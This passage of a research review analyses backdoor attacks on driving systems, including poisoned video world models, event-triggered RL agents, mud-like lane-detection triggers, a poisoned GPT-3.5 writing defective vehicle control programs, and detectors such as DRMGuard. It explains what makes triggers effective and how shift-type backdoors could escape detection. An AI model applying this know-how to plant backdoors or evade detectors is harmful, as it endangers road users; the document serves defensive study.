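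A small experiment in the 2022 paper shows how strongly such a hint can steer learning. The researchers trained a network on values of $1.5x^5 + 2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where this curve is close to $1.5x^4 + 2x$. They then tested it between 1 and 2, where the two curves separate. With $x^5$ as an extra input, the network followed the correct curve with a typical error of 0.24. With $x^4$ instead, it followed $1.5x^4 + 2x$ almost as closely, although the training values were the same. Neither paper studies backdoors, so what these results imply for triggered actions remains a prediction.

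### A rider who vanishes from the predicted video

*BadDreamer* attacks a two-part system that depends on several frames at both stages. The first part, a video world model called VaViM, takes four frames from a front camera and predicts the next four piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. The second part, VaVAM, plans a path from VaViM's internal features.

The attackers started from a public version of VaViM and trained it further on nuScenes clips, each with four observed frames and four future ones. The yellow-helmeted delivery rider appeared in the observed frames of 5% of the clips but never in the future ones, so VaViM learned that the rider disappears. They then froze VaViM's weights and trained the planner on correct paths.

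The table includes a cleanly trained control and a weaker attack. An erasure counts only if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames.

| Training | Rider visible in | Rider erased | Planner drove on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | all four frames | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | all four frames | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | all four frames | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
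| Clean | some or all frames | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 2.5% poisoned | some or all frames | 77.6% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| 5% poisoned | some or all frames | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The control shows that the backdoor accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 86.2% success rate. The planner probably doesn't simply ignore riders, because in the clean system it drove on in only about 6% of the tests where the rider stayed in the predicted video. With 5% poisoning, it drove on in more than half of such tests, which suggests that the attack corrupted VaViM's internal features even where the predicted video looked right.

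However, that last comparison may be based on very few cases. Eight of the nine rates for a rider visible in all four frames match a whole number out of 80, after rounding. If there were 80 tests, the rider stayed in the predicted video in only six of them.

Among the look-alikes, the blue-clothed rider disappeared from the predicted video in 34.2% of tests and the yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Their joint rates, 24.6% and 31.4%, are about 2 and 2.5 times the 12.5% in the control, where the clean system was shown the real trigger, so similar objects probably activate the backdoor sometimes.

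*BadDreamer* includes a further test that bears directly on temporal features, in which the rider appears in only the last two of the four observed frames instead of all four. The paper illustrates this test with four example scenes but gives no success rates. The closest available numbers are in the lower half of the table, where the rider may be missing from some frames.

*BadDreamer* treats the lower rates there as evidence that the backdoor responds to a persistent trigger rather than a single image. The control weakens this evidence. With 5% poisoning, the erasure rate falls 14 points, from 92.5% to 78.4%, but the clean system's rate also falls, from 18.8% to 11.3%, so the two sets of scenes evidently differ in other ways. After subtracting the clean rates, the backdoor's contribution drops by only about 7 points, which could easily be chance with 80 tests. For both failures together,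 the same subtraction leaves a drop of about 15 points, which is less likely to be chance.

The lower half also mixes short and full exposures. If half of its tests showed the rider in all four frames and succeeded 92.5% of the time, the rest would have succeeded about 64% of the time. That would suggest that partial exposure weakens this backdoor but doesn't disable it.

None of this establishes whether using four frames made the system easier or harder to backdoor than using one. The attack does aim to produce a false prediction of what the scene will look like next, and a network like DAVE-2 makes no such prediction. The poisoned systems performed no worse than the control on clean clips, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. The researchers compared planned paths with what a safe driver would do and did not let the system drive.

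### Events as triggers

A network with memory could respond to a trigger that no single frame contains, such as a car that changes lanes and then slows down. In the three studies of such triggers described next, the networks receive positions, speeds or distances instead of camera images.

*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) comes closest to testing memory on its own. The networks learned to drive in a simulator by trial and error, and the attacker controlled the training. The trigger is a timed series of manoeuvres by a nearby car, lasting four or five steps. The attacker rewards the network for crashing after the trigger, and the attack succeeds if the victim crashes within a set time. Yu and Liu compared a network with recurrence, one with attention and one with both. The attention compares vehicles at a single moment, not over time.

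| Scenario | Recurrence only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 39% | 4% | 100% |
| Highway, second trigger | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 79% | 31% | 98.5% |

The network without memory almost never learned the trigger, except at the roundabout. Even there, the backdoor may explain little of the 31%, since this network crashed on 36% of ordinary roundabout trips. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 31% covers a short period after the trigger and the 36% covers a whole trip.

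Memory is thus very useful for recognising a sequence. The gap between recurrence alone and the combined network is harder to explain, because the recurrent network had not finished learning after 10,000 practice drives, and the combined network also had a different design and drove better in general. Yu and Liu limited their triggers to ten steps because gated recurrent units retain longer histories poorly, so this kind of memory also limits how long an event trigger can be.

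Sequences are not always better triggers than fixed positions. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* compares several triggers on a network that forecasts vehicle paths from a map and two seconds of past movement. The false label was always a path on which the target vehicle brakes. The table shows the average distance between the predicted path and this false path when 30% of the training data was poisoned. The unpoisoned network's ordinary error was 3.5 metres.

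| Trigger | Distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| A car 25 metres ahead or behind | about 3.4 m |
| A car braking at a random position | 4.1 m |
| A car slowing, speeding up and slowing again in a fixed pattern | 2.9 m |
| Two cars moving in step | 2.4 m |

Braking was the hardest trigger to learn, and it raised the error on clean data to more than 5 metres. Its form depended on the car's initial speed, while the slow-fast-slow pattern was the same every time. The position triggers often occur in ordinary traffic, when a car happens to be 25 metres ahead or behind, and the correct label then contradicts the attacker's. Combining braking with a set position avoided much of this conflict, and with only 5% of the data poisoned, the network predicted the attacker's path about as accurately as it predicted ordinary ones. A trigger's rarity and consistency therefore seem to matter more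 than whether it unfolds over time.

A network may not need memory to respond to an event. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* covers five driving agents that learn from recorded trips. At each moment, an agent receives the car's own state, directions to the next points on its route and simulated laser distances to its surroundings. The published description of these inputs includes nothing from earlier moments. The attackers poisoned 10% of the data, using three events and two target actions. For one agent, the table shows the share of trips that failed when the event occurred, averaged over three levels of road difficulty.

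| Event | Target: sharp left turn | Target: sudden braking |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes, another overtakes | 96% | 77% |
| One car brakes, another overtakes | 73% | 70% |

Without the event, the agents poisoned to turn left failed on 16 to 18% of trips. A failed trip doesn't prove that the car turned left, since any crash counts as a failure. Still, the failure rates with and without the event differ greatly, and the agent probably detected the event from the cars' positions at a single moment. Two cars passing side by side create an unusual pattern of distances, which a network can recognise without using earlier observations.

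A further test supports this reading. In an early version of the attack, manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two, also set off the backdoor and made 78 to 100% of trips fail. When the attackers added examples of similar manoeuvres with correct actions to the training data, the failure rate fell to 13% or less. The agent had at first learned a looser cue than the attackers intended.

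The main comparison covers three of the five agents. Behavioural cloning, the method closest to how many camera-based networks learn, was the least affected. On average, 64% of its trips failed with the trigger and 38% without it, compared with 100% and 16% for the most affected agent. On the hardest roads, the trigger did not raise behavioural cloning's failure rate (31% with the trigger, 35% without), but the car's average distance from a clean agent's path still rose more than tenfold. Behavioural cloning may have been less affected partly because the attackers changed both actions and rewards, and it ignores rewards. Such a large gap between training methods is a reason not to attribute differences between driving networks to memory alone.

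### Taking the past away

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* tests the role of past information directly by removing it, using the trigger that combines braking and position. When the network received only each vehicle's last position, its average error on clean data rose by just 2 centimetres. The distance between its predictions and the attacker's path rose by 2 metres at a poisoning rate of 10%, but by only 30 centimetres at 30%.

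Past movement therefore helped this network learn the backdoor when poisoned examples were scarce, but with more of them, position alone was nearly enough. Randomly hiding half of each past track had a smaller effect, adding 50 centimetres at 10% poisoning and about 10 at 30%. But removing past movement also removes the braking, which is half of the trigger, so the experiment can't show whether memory would make a network more or less responsive to a trigger that is complete in every frame, such as a patch or a parked object.

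That question needs a camera-based network and a trigger that doesn't depend on time. Researchers could train three versions of one frame-stacking network on the same poisoned recordings:

| Version | Frames it receives |
|---|---|
| A | the last four frames in order |
| B | the newest frame, repeated four times |
| C | the last four frames in random order |

A and B have the same number of weights, so a difference between them would come from the past frames. Comparing A with C would show whether the order of the frames matters. All three versions should also receive the car's speed. Otherwise, A and C could estimate it from past frames but B could not, and experiments by Wen and colleagues show how much speed information can change driving.

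The test should show the trigger for one, two, three and four frames, and record how far the output moves towards the target and how long the shift lasts after the trigger disappears. It should also compare two kinds of poisoned data, one with the trigger in all four frames of every poisoned stack and one that includes the moment when the trigger first appears. If the reasoning about stacked weights is right, version A will respond weakly to a one-frame trigger after training on the first kind of data, but almost as strongly as version B after training on the second.

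## When does a triggered output become a crash?

A wrong steering value causes a crash only if it lasts too long, or comes at too bad a moment, to be corrected in time. Tests on recorded images can't show whether this happens, because the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. In closed-loop tests, where the outputs move the vehicle, a brief error may disappear within a few frames, while a longer one can carry the vehicle into scenes unlike its training data. The closed-loop evidence on backdoors comes mostly from simulators and small robots. Studies of other attacks give a better idea of what emergency braking or a driver could prevent.

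### How far a steering error carries a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along the centre of a straight lane when a trigger turns its front wheels 1 degree too far to the right. With 2.7 metres between the axles, the car follows a circle with a radius $r$ of about 155 metres. At speed $v$, its sideways drift after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y = \frac{v^2 t^2}{2r}$$

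and it points $vt/r$ radians away from the lane.

| Duration of the error | Frames at 20 per second | Sideways drift | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 | 0.003 m | 0.4° |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 0.08 m | 1.9° |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 0.32 m | 3.7° |
| 1 s | 20 | 1.29 m | 7.4° |

A car 2.09 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.755 metres of room on each side. If the wrong output persists, the car touches the line after 0.76 seconds. One wrong frame hardly matters, but the drift grows with the square of the time the error lasts.

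The heading error also outlasts the trigger. If the wheels return to straight after half a second, the car still points 3.7 degrees to the right and reaches the line a third of a second later. Steering equally hard to the left for another half-second would straighten the car, but it would drift 0.65 metres in total. By this calculation, an equally strong correction can keep the car in its lane only if the steering error lasts no longer than about 0.54 seconds, or 11 frames.

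Real steering also takes time to move. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied a lane-centring system that limits how fast the steering angle can change. At 45 mph (72 km/h), even a wrong decision of 90 degrees on a single frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The attack therefore had to mislead the system on many frames in a row, using a printed road patch. The patch was computed to fool an untampered network, but a backdoor that produced the same steering would cause the same drift. In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average, not much longer than in the example.

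However, wrong information doesn't always lead to danger. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) attacks cars that share data about their surroundings. In closed-loop simulations, making a stopped vehicle appear outside the victim's lane delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases. The opposite attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads.

### Why errors can build up

Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy what a good driver did in the situations that driver encountered. A large error puts the car outside those situations, and the network's next output may be wrong because the scene is unfamiliar. That output can take the car even further from the training data, so the errors compound.

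A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network makes a mistake on 1 frame in 1,000 and drives for 1,000 frames. If it always recovers at once, it produces one wrong output on average. If its first mistake takes it into scenes where every later output is wrong, the expected number is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 368$$

The two networks would have the same error on recorded images of good driving. Real networks fall somewhere between them. The shifted and rotated views in NVIDIA's training data, for example, train a network to return to the lane after a small drift.

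A trigger can prevent this recovery for as long as it stays in view. If the backdoor replaces the normal output with a fixed right turn, the network keeps turning right however far the car has drifted. If the backdoor only adds a shift $b$ to the normal output, the network still responds to the drift. Let $k$ be the correction it applies per metre of drift. Once the car has settled, the shift and the correction cancel, which leaves it off centre by

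$$y = \frac{b}{k}$$

If the steering shifts 1 degree to the right and the correction is 2 degrees per metre off centre (invented values), the car settles half a metre to the right, still inside its lane. A closed-loop test could therefore distinguish these two kinds of backdoor.

### A hundred triggered steps in a racing game

When the trigger appears can matter as much as how reliably it works. Kalra and colleagues tested this on racing networks they had poisoned so that a red patch or a noise patch made the network press the gas. Each attacked run allowed 100 triggered steps, either chosen at random or limited to steps where the network was almost certain of an action other than gas. The table gives the mean reward over 100 runs, with the standard error in brackets.

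| Patch | No trigger | Random steps | Steps where the network was most certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 832.74 (12.84) | 794.96 (15.12) | −4731.69 (1178.56) |
| Noise | 858.38 (9.31) | 841.96 (8.30) | 577.43 (16.46) |

When the network is nearly certain which action to take, usually only one action is suitable, as in a sharp bend. Accelerating there can send the car off the track. (The paper's closing discussion describes these as moments of high uncertainty, the opposite of what its method selects.) With either patch, the drop in performance from random triggering was small enough that it could be due to chance.

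Certainty may not be the only reason for the difference. Without a trigger, the network chose gas on about 30% of frames, so roughly 30 of the 100 random triggers would have changed nothing, whereas every trigger in the other version targeted a different action from the one the network would have chosen. The steps selected in that version probably also came in unbroken runs, because neighbouring frames in a bend look alike, which would have given the car little chance to recover between triggers. Triggering equally long runs at random times would separate the effect of certainty from that of duration.

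The large standard error means that scores varied widely among the attacked runs with the red patch. With 100 runs, it implies a standard deviation of about 11,800, more than twice the size of the mean. If 82 runs had scored about 800 and 18 had scored about −30,000, the mean and standard error would have nearly matched the published values. The published mean therefore shows that some runs went disastrously wrong, but not that a typical run did.

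The size of the negative score also depends on how the game applies penalties. The standard version deducts 0.1 points per frame and 100 points for leaving the playing field, which ends the run, so a run of 1,000 frames could hardly score below −200. In the test runs, the game probably continued after the car left the field and applied the penalty repeatedly. The share of runs in which the car left the track would measure danger more clearly than the mean reward.

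The noise patch was less harmful, perhaps because it failed more often and each failure gives the network a chance to correct its course. At the success rates estimated earlier, about 95% for the red patch and 72% for the noise patch, the red patch would work on ten frames in a row 60% of the time and the noise patch 4% of the time if frames were independent. Neighbouring frames aren't independent, so the real gap is probably smaller.

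### Mud on the road and on the lens

On a real road, the trigger's appearance changes as the vehicle moves. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with BadLANE, an attack whose trigger has no fixed shape. The trigger is scattered brown pixels that resemble mud, with a different pattern and position in each poisoned image. The annotations for these images are altered to move the lanes 60 pixels sideways, and the poisoning rate is 10%.

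They then edited the test images to imitate changes in viewpoint, light and weather. The table shows success rates on the lane detector LaneATT. The traffic cones are a trigger from an earlier attack.

| Change to the test images | White square | Traffic cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| New position | 53.4% | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| New viewpoint | 85.6% | 64.1% | 94.4% |
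| New size | 62.9% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Sunlight | 76.8% | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.3% | 52.4% | 94.1% |

Rates near 53% probably mean the attack failed completely. PolyLaneNet, another of the four detectors, scored between 52.6% and 52.9% with the white square under every condition, including no change at all. One likely reason is that the measure also gives credit for image rows that contain no lane. The success rates that Liao and colleagues reported for mud and cones on the same highway dataset may have a similar floor.

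PolyLaneNet did learn the cones (89%) and the mud (87%) when the test images were unchanged, so it resisted only some of the triggers.

Much of the mud's advantage came from varied training data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mud with a brown square in a fixed place, the attack's average success rate against LaneATT was 71% under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size. Shapeless mud in random places raised it to 92%. Under changes of light and weather, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with the mud alone and 93% when training also included simulated weather.

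In another experiment, a poisoned LaneATT steered a small robot along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h, with 20 runs per condition. An attack counted as successful if the robot left its lane.

| Condition | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

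This is good evidence that the wrong lanes can steer a moving vehicle out of its lane. However, the experiment did not include an unpoisoned detector with the same stickers and dirt, and dirt on the lens could disturb any detector. The robot was also slow, taking 3.6 seconds to travel a metre, while a car at 72 km/h takes a twentieth of a second, about one camera frame. A mark on the road would therefore influence far fewer outputs at the car's speed, although dirt on the lens would stay in view.

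### A printed picture in front of a full-size vehicle

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, tested a printed trigger on a full-size autonomous vehicle. They attacked a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than a steering network. The model turns a person's instruction into a short control program for the vehicle. They poisoned the examples it learns from so that certain words in the instruction made it write a program with a hidden defect. The defect took effect when the vehicle's camera software recognised a printed picture of a dog in a helmet.

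The vehicle was supposed to stop at some cardboard boxes, but it hit them in 8 of 10 trials with the picture and in none without it. The software recognised the picture in 8 of the 10 trials, and the researchers attribute the two misses to distance and viewing angle. With only 10 trials, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

In three of the eight successful attacks, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half-second. Even hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, cuts speed by only about 14 km/h in that time, so it can make a collision less severe but often can't prevent it.

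The test shows that a sheet of A4 paper can be large enough for a vehicle's camera software to recognise. It doesn't show how easily a steering network would learn the picture as a trigger, because a program explicitly linked recognition to the harmful action. This test and the robot test both used plainly visible triggers, and fainter ones may be lost in the camera's image processing.

### A trigger that works through the vehicle's dynamics

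A backdoor can cause a crash without any single output being badly wrong. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked the controllers that turn a planned speed or path into throttle, braking and steering commands. These are short formulas with a few constants, which engineers can tune from recorded data. Poisoning that data produces constants that amplify disturbances repeating at one particular frequency, much as a swing goes higher when pushed at the right interval. The vehicle drives normally when there are no disturbances at that frequency.

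In one simulation, the attacker's car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the victim hit the vehicle between them. This worked every time with strong acceleration. With gentler acceleration it worked 33% or 78% of the time, depending on the controller, and it never worked on controllers without the backdoor.

In a lane-keeping test, road patches made the measured lane position oscillate just strongly enough for an unpoisoned car to touch the line. The same disturbance pushed 62% of the backdoored car's width over the line. With the lane and car sizes from the drift example, the unpoisoned car strayed at most 0.755 metres from the lane centre and the backdoored car about 2.05 metres. A test on separate recorded frames could easily miss this kind of failure, because the danger comes from how each movement of the car affects the next measurement.

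### What braking, other sensors and drivers could catch

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured what several safeguards could prevent. The researchers ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, in a simulator and altered its outputs directly, using errors that earlier patch attacks had caused. The results therefore apply to wrong outputs from any cause, although a backdoor might produce larger or longer-lasting errors.

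The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 mph. Without safeguards, every run with altered outputs ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs with unaltered outputs. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | Wrong distance to the car ahead | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
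| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |

Emergency braking was fully effective against wrong distances, but only when it had its own sensor. A separate radar might stop a car whose backdoored planner ignores a delivery rider. DroNet has no independent check, because its steering and collision outputs come from the same network and camera.

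Steering errors were much harder to stop. Emergency braking prevented some of the accidents they caused because the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so the brakes stopped it before it left the lane. On an empty road there would be nothing to brake for. Even with obstacles present, braking may come too late or not at all. When Sato and colleagues injected the steering from their patch attack into a real car, the car hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials, even with emergency braking switched on.

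A limit on steering commands can slow the drift but cannot prevent it. The 1-degree error in the drift example makes the car follow the same path as an ordinary bend with a radius of 155 metres, so any limit that lets the car take such a bend also permits the error.

Drivers often have too little time to correct wrong steering. At 72 km/h, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds can keep the car from touching the lane line only if the wheels are off by less than about a tenth of a degree. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents from wrong steering, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always noticed the problem, but a distracted person might not notice it.

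Safeguards can also interfere with one another. With both kinds of error, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, limits on the commands and emergency braking together prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver's steering. Their results suggest that the command limits caused it instead, since the driver and the limits prevented 38% without emergency braking.

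Emergency braking does not protect against a backdoor that makes the vehicle brake suddenly. The attack on shared data in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* slowed the victim vehicle by 52% on average within a second, on roads where it had no reason to brake. Whether that causes a crash depends mainly on how close the driver behind is and how they react.

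## Can such backdoors be detected or removed?

Emergency braking and attentive drivers can respond only after a backdoor has changed the vehicle's steering, so developers would rather find the backdoor before the vehicle drives. In tests on networks that estimate gaze direction or head pose, Du and colleagues detected most of the backdoored networks and removed most of the trigger's effect. Nobody appears to have repeated this on a network that steers a car or drone. Most defences that researchers have tried on lane detection and simulated driving agents did little.

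### Why detectors need a list of classes

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a typical detector for classifiers. For each class, it computes the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to that class. These patches are broadly similar in size in a clean network, but in a backdoored one the attacker's target class needs a much smaller patch because the network has learned a shortcut to it.

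A steering angle has no such list of classes. A defender could create one by dividing the range, as *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* did with left, straight and right. Steps of 0.05 rad between −0.8 and 0.8 would give 33 values, which is few enough to search. A harder problem is that neighbouring angles are not separate alternatives. A patch that pushes the output to 0.8 rad also brings it close to 0.75, so patch sizes would change gradually along the range and no single value would stand out. A network that predicts a path has too many possible targets to search. If a path has 17 points with two coordinates each, allowing ten values per coordinate gives 10³⁴ targets.

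Du and colleagues describe another difference. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few strongly active units can decide the answer regardless of the others. A network with a continuous output instead adds up contributions from all the features in its last layer. The trigger has to control the whole sum, so a defence that looks for a few suspicious units may find none.

### Searching for a trigger without knowing the target

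DRMGuard, a method by Du and colleagues, searches for a small image change that makes the network give the same output for every image, without assuming what that output is. It also uses their finding that a trigger makes the angle between the network's internal features and its output weights nearly constant.

The search trains a small generator network $G$, which turns each clean image $x_i$ into an altered image $x'_i$. Training minimises

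$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x'_i)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x'_i-x_i\|_1 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha'_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_i)}$$

The first term is the variance of the network's outputs across the altered images. The second is the average size of the change, summed over all pixels. In the third, $\alpha_i$ is the feature angle for the clean image and $\alpha'_i$ is the angle for the altered one. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the first and third terms. If a network has several outputs, the method averages their variances. If the altered images produced outputs of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the variance would be tiny and the estimated target would be their mean, 0.80.

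The generator can cheat by destroying the part of the picture that the network relies on. In one gaze experiment it scribbled over the eyes, and a network that can't see the eyes gives much the same answer for every face, with or without a backdoor. To prevent this, Du and colleagues measure how strongly each pixel affects the output and rescale the result to a map $T$ with values from 0 to 1. The altered image then becomes

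$$x' = (1-T)\odot G(x) + T\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The generator can freely change pixels that hardly matter but can barely touch the eyes. When Du and colleagues left out either this step or the angle term, the method labelled all ten clean networks as backdoored.

In its last step, DRMGuard flags a network as backdoored if the change the search needed averages less than 3% of the summed pixel values of the brightest clean image. If that image has an average brightness of 150 out of 255, the limit is 4.5 levels per pixel. A 20-by-20-pixel patch that changes each pixel it covers by 200 levels produces an average change of 1.6 levels per pixel across a 224-by-224 image, well under the limit. The search takes about 16 minutes on one graphics processor.

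### How well the search worked

Du and colleagues trained ten backdoored gaze networks with each of four attacks and compared them with ten clean networks. For each attack, DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one clean network, an accuracy of 95%. The table compares DRMGuard with two detectors designed for classifiers, which Du and colleagues adapted so that the search itself selects the target. The second, FeatureRE, looks for internal units whose values stay nearly constant when the trigger is present. Each number in the table is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

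| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Red patch, "clean label" | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Warp | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Per-image pattern | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse's score of 0.005 is far worse than guessing: the backdoored networks almost always looked less suspicious than the clean ones. This may be because the adapted search, when run on a clean network, can settle on whichever output is easiest to reach, such as an average gaze direction. Reversing the decision rule would catch this attack but miss the warp attack, and a defender doesn't know which to expect.

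DRMGuard's perfect scores show that some threshold would have separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones, but the fixed 3% threshold misclassified some. In a larger test with the warp, it caught 29 of 30 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 5 of 30 clean ones. At these error rates, if one in 100 networks a company received had a backdoor, only about one in 18 flagged networks would be backdoored. The method would therefore be more useful for choosing which networks to examine further than for rejecting a supplier's work outright.

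Accuracy also varied with the data and the architecture, although the attack was the warp throughout.

| Dataset and network | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze (gaze), ResNet18 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MPIIFaceGaze (gaze), ResNet34 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MPIIFaceGaze (gaze), MobileNetV1 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ColumbiaGaze (gaze), ResNet18 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
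| Biwi Kinect (head pose), ResNet18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pandora (head pose), ResNet18 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

MobileNetV1 had the smallest attack error of the three gaze networks, so a more precise backdoor isn't necessarily easier to find.

The method's results also depend on its settings. On MPIIFaceGaze, raising $\lambda_2$ from 600 to 1,000 cut false alarms from five in ten to none, while Du and colleagues used 100 for head pose. Anyone applying the method to steering would need to choose new settings, preferably by testing it on networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

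Du and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the detection method and trained the network to avoid the clustering of angles that reveals the backdoor. This made the attack less precise, raising its error from 1.51 to 5.71 degrees, but detection accuracy stayed at 95%. A different attempt to evade detection might do better.

### Where a steering network could defeat the search

DRMGuard assumes that every triggered image produces the same output. Suppose a backdoor instead adds a fixed shift $b$ to the normal steering $g(x)$. Then

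$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(x)+b\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(g(x)\big)$$

so the trigger doesn't make the outputs agree, and the search has no reason to find it. The same is true of lane-detection attacks in which the false lane depends on the scene. As the success rates that Costales and colleagues measured can't rule out a mere shift, it is uncertain whether DRMGuard would have caught even their simple patch.

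Ordinary driving data could also cause false alarms. Most roads are nearly straight, so a clean steering network already gives similar outputs for most frames, and a small image change might make those outputs almost identical. Choosing clean images with many left and right bends should reduce this. Both difficulties are inferences from how the method works.

### Removing the backdoor

Du and colleagues repair a network by adding the recovered trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels and training the network further. They compared this repair with three alternatives on a gaze network backdoored with the warp. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images. Fine-pruning removes units that are rarely active on clean images before fine-tuning. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) removes units that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. The table shows the average error on triggered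 images after each treatment.

| Treatment | Distance from attacker's target | Distance from correct gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31° | 15.90° |
| Training with recovered triggers | 15.36° | 3.29° |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 13.96° | 4.32° |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68° | 16.82° |
| ANP | 4.92° | 13.13° |

Fine-pruning moved the outputs more than 5 degrees away from the attacker's target but slightly further from the correct steering angle. A car with a fine-pruned network might still swerve when the trigger appeared, but at a different angle. Measured by attack success rate alone, this would count as an improvement.

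Plain fine-tuning achieved about 92% of the full repair's error reduction without needing to find the trigger. This is a little surprising, because clean images don't directly train a network to stop responding to a trigger. Suppose again that the output contains a term $b\,t$, where $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. On clean images $b$ has no effect on the loss, so further training doesn't change it. Training on images with recovered triggers and correct labels pushes $b$ towards zero, because $t$ is then 1.

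Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so fine-tuning can disturb a backdoor by accident. This is probably more likely with a warp, which bends the edges the network uses for its normal task, than with a bright patch in a corner. Du and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning only on the warp. Their full repair reduced the error against the correct gaze from 14.85 to 3.59 degrees for the red patch and from 14.40 to 3.50 degrees for the per-image pattern. They don't report the repaired networks' errors on clean images, so the effect on normal performance is unknown.

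The repair also needs plenty of trustworthy data. Du and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset. For the main gaze dataset, that is about 4,500 labelled photographs of the same 15 people as in the training set. The equivalent for a car would be trusted recordings from the same camera on similar roads. A developer that bought all its driving data from one supplier might not have such recordings.

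### Defences tried on lanes, driving agents and drones

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested fine-pruning on the lane detector SCNN. Removing a few units left the backdoor working, and removing more made lane detection much worse with and without the trigger. The paper also tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, but the traffic cones that served as the trigger were still present in the filtered example. The filtering result may not hold for faint triggers, since Hammoud and Ghanem found that compressing an image could disable theirs almost completely.

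The same researchers ruled out Neural Cleanse and STRIP because lane detectors have no classes. STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones and flags it if the predicted class rarely changes. A version for steering could measure the spread of the outputs instead, but it would have the same trouble as DRMGuard with shifts and straight roads. For attacks that hide the poisoned picture until software shrinks it, people can simply inspect the training images after shrinking, when the cones and the mismatched lanes become visible.

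*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* tested a defence that smooths the recorded trajectories before training. For agents poisoned to brake, smoothing reduced the share of trips that failed when the trigger was present from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but for agents poisoned to turn left, the share stayed at 100%. A clean agent failed on none of the easy trips and about a fifth of the harder ones, so little of the braking backdoor's effect remained on harder roads.

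They attribute the difference to turning, which they consider a more complex action than braking. The trigger was apparently the same in both cases, so disguising it can't be the only way smoothing worked. They also tried limiting each sample's influence on training and adding random noise, but every trip still failed. This defence targets samples that change the weights unusually strongly, and the poisoned samples probably did not. These agents receive positions and distances instead of camera images, so the results don't show how well either defence would work on a camera-based network.

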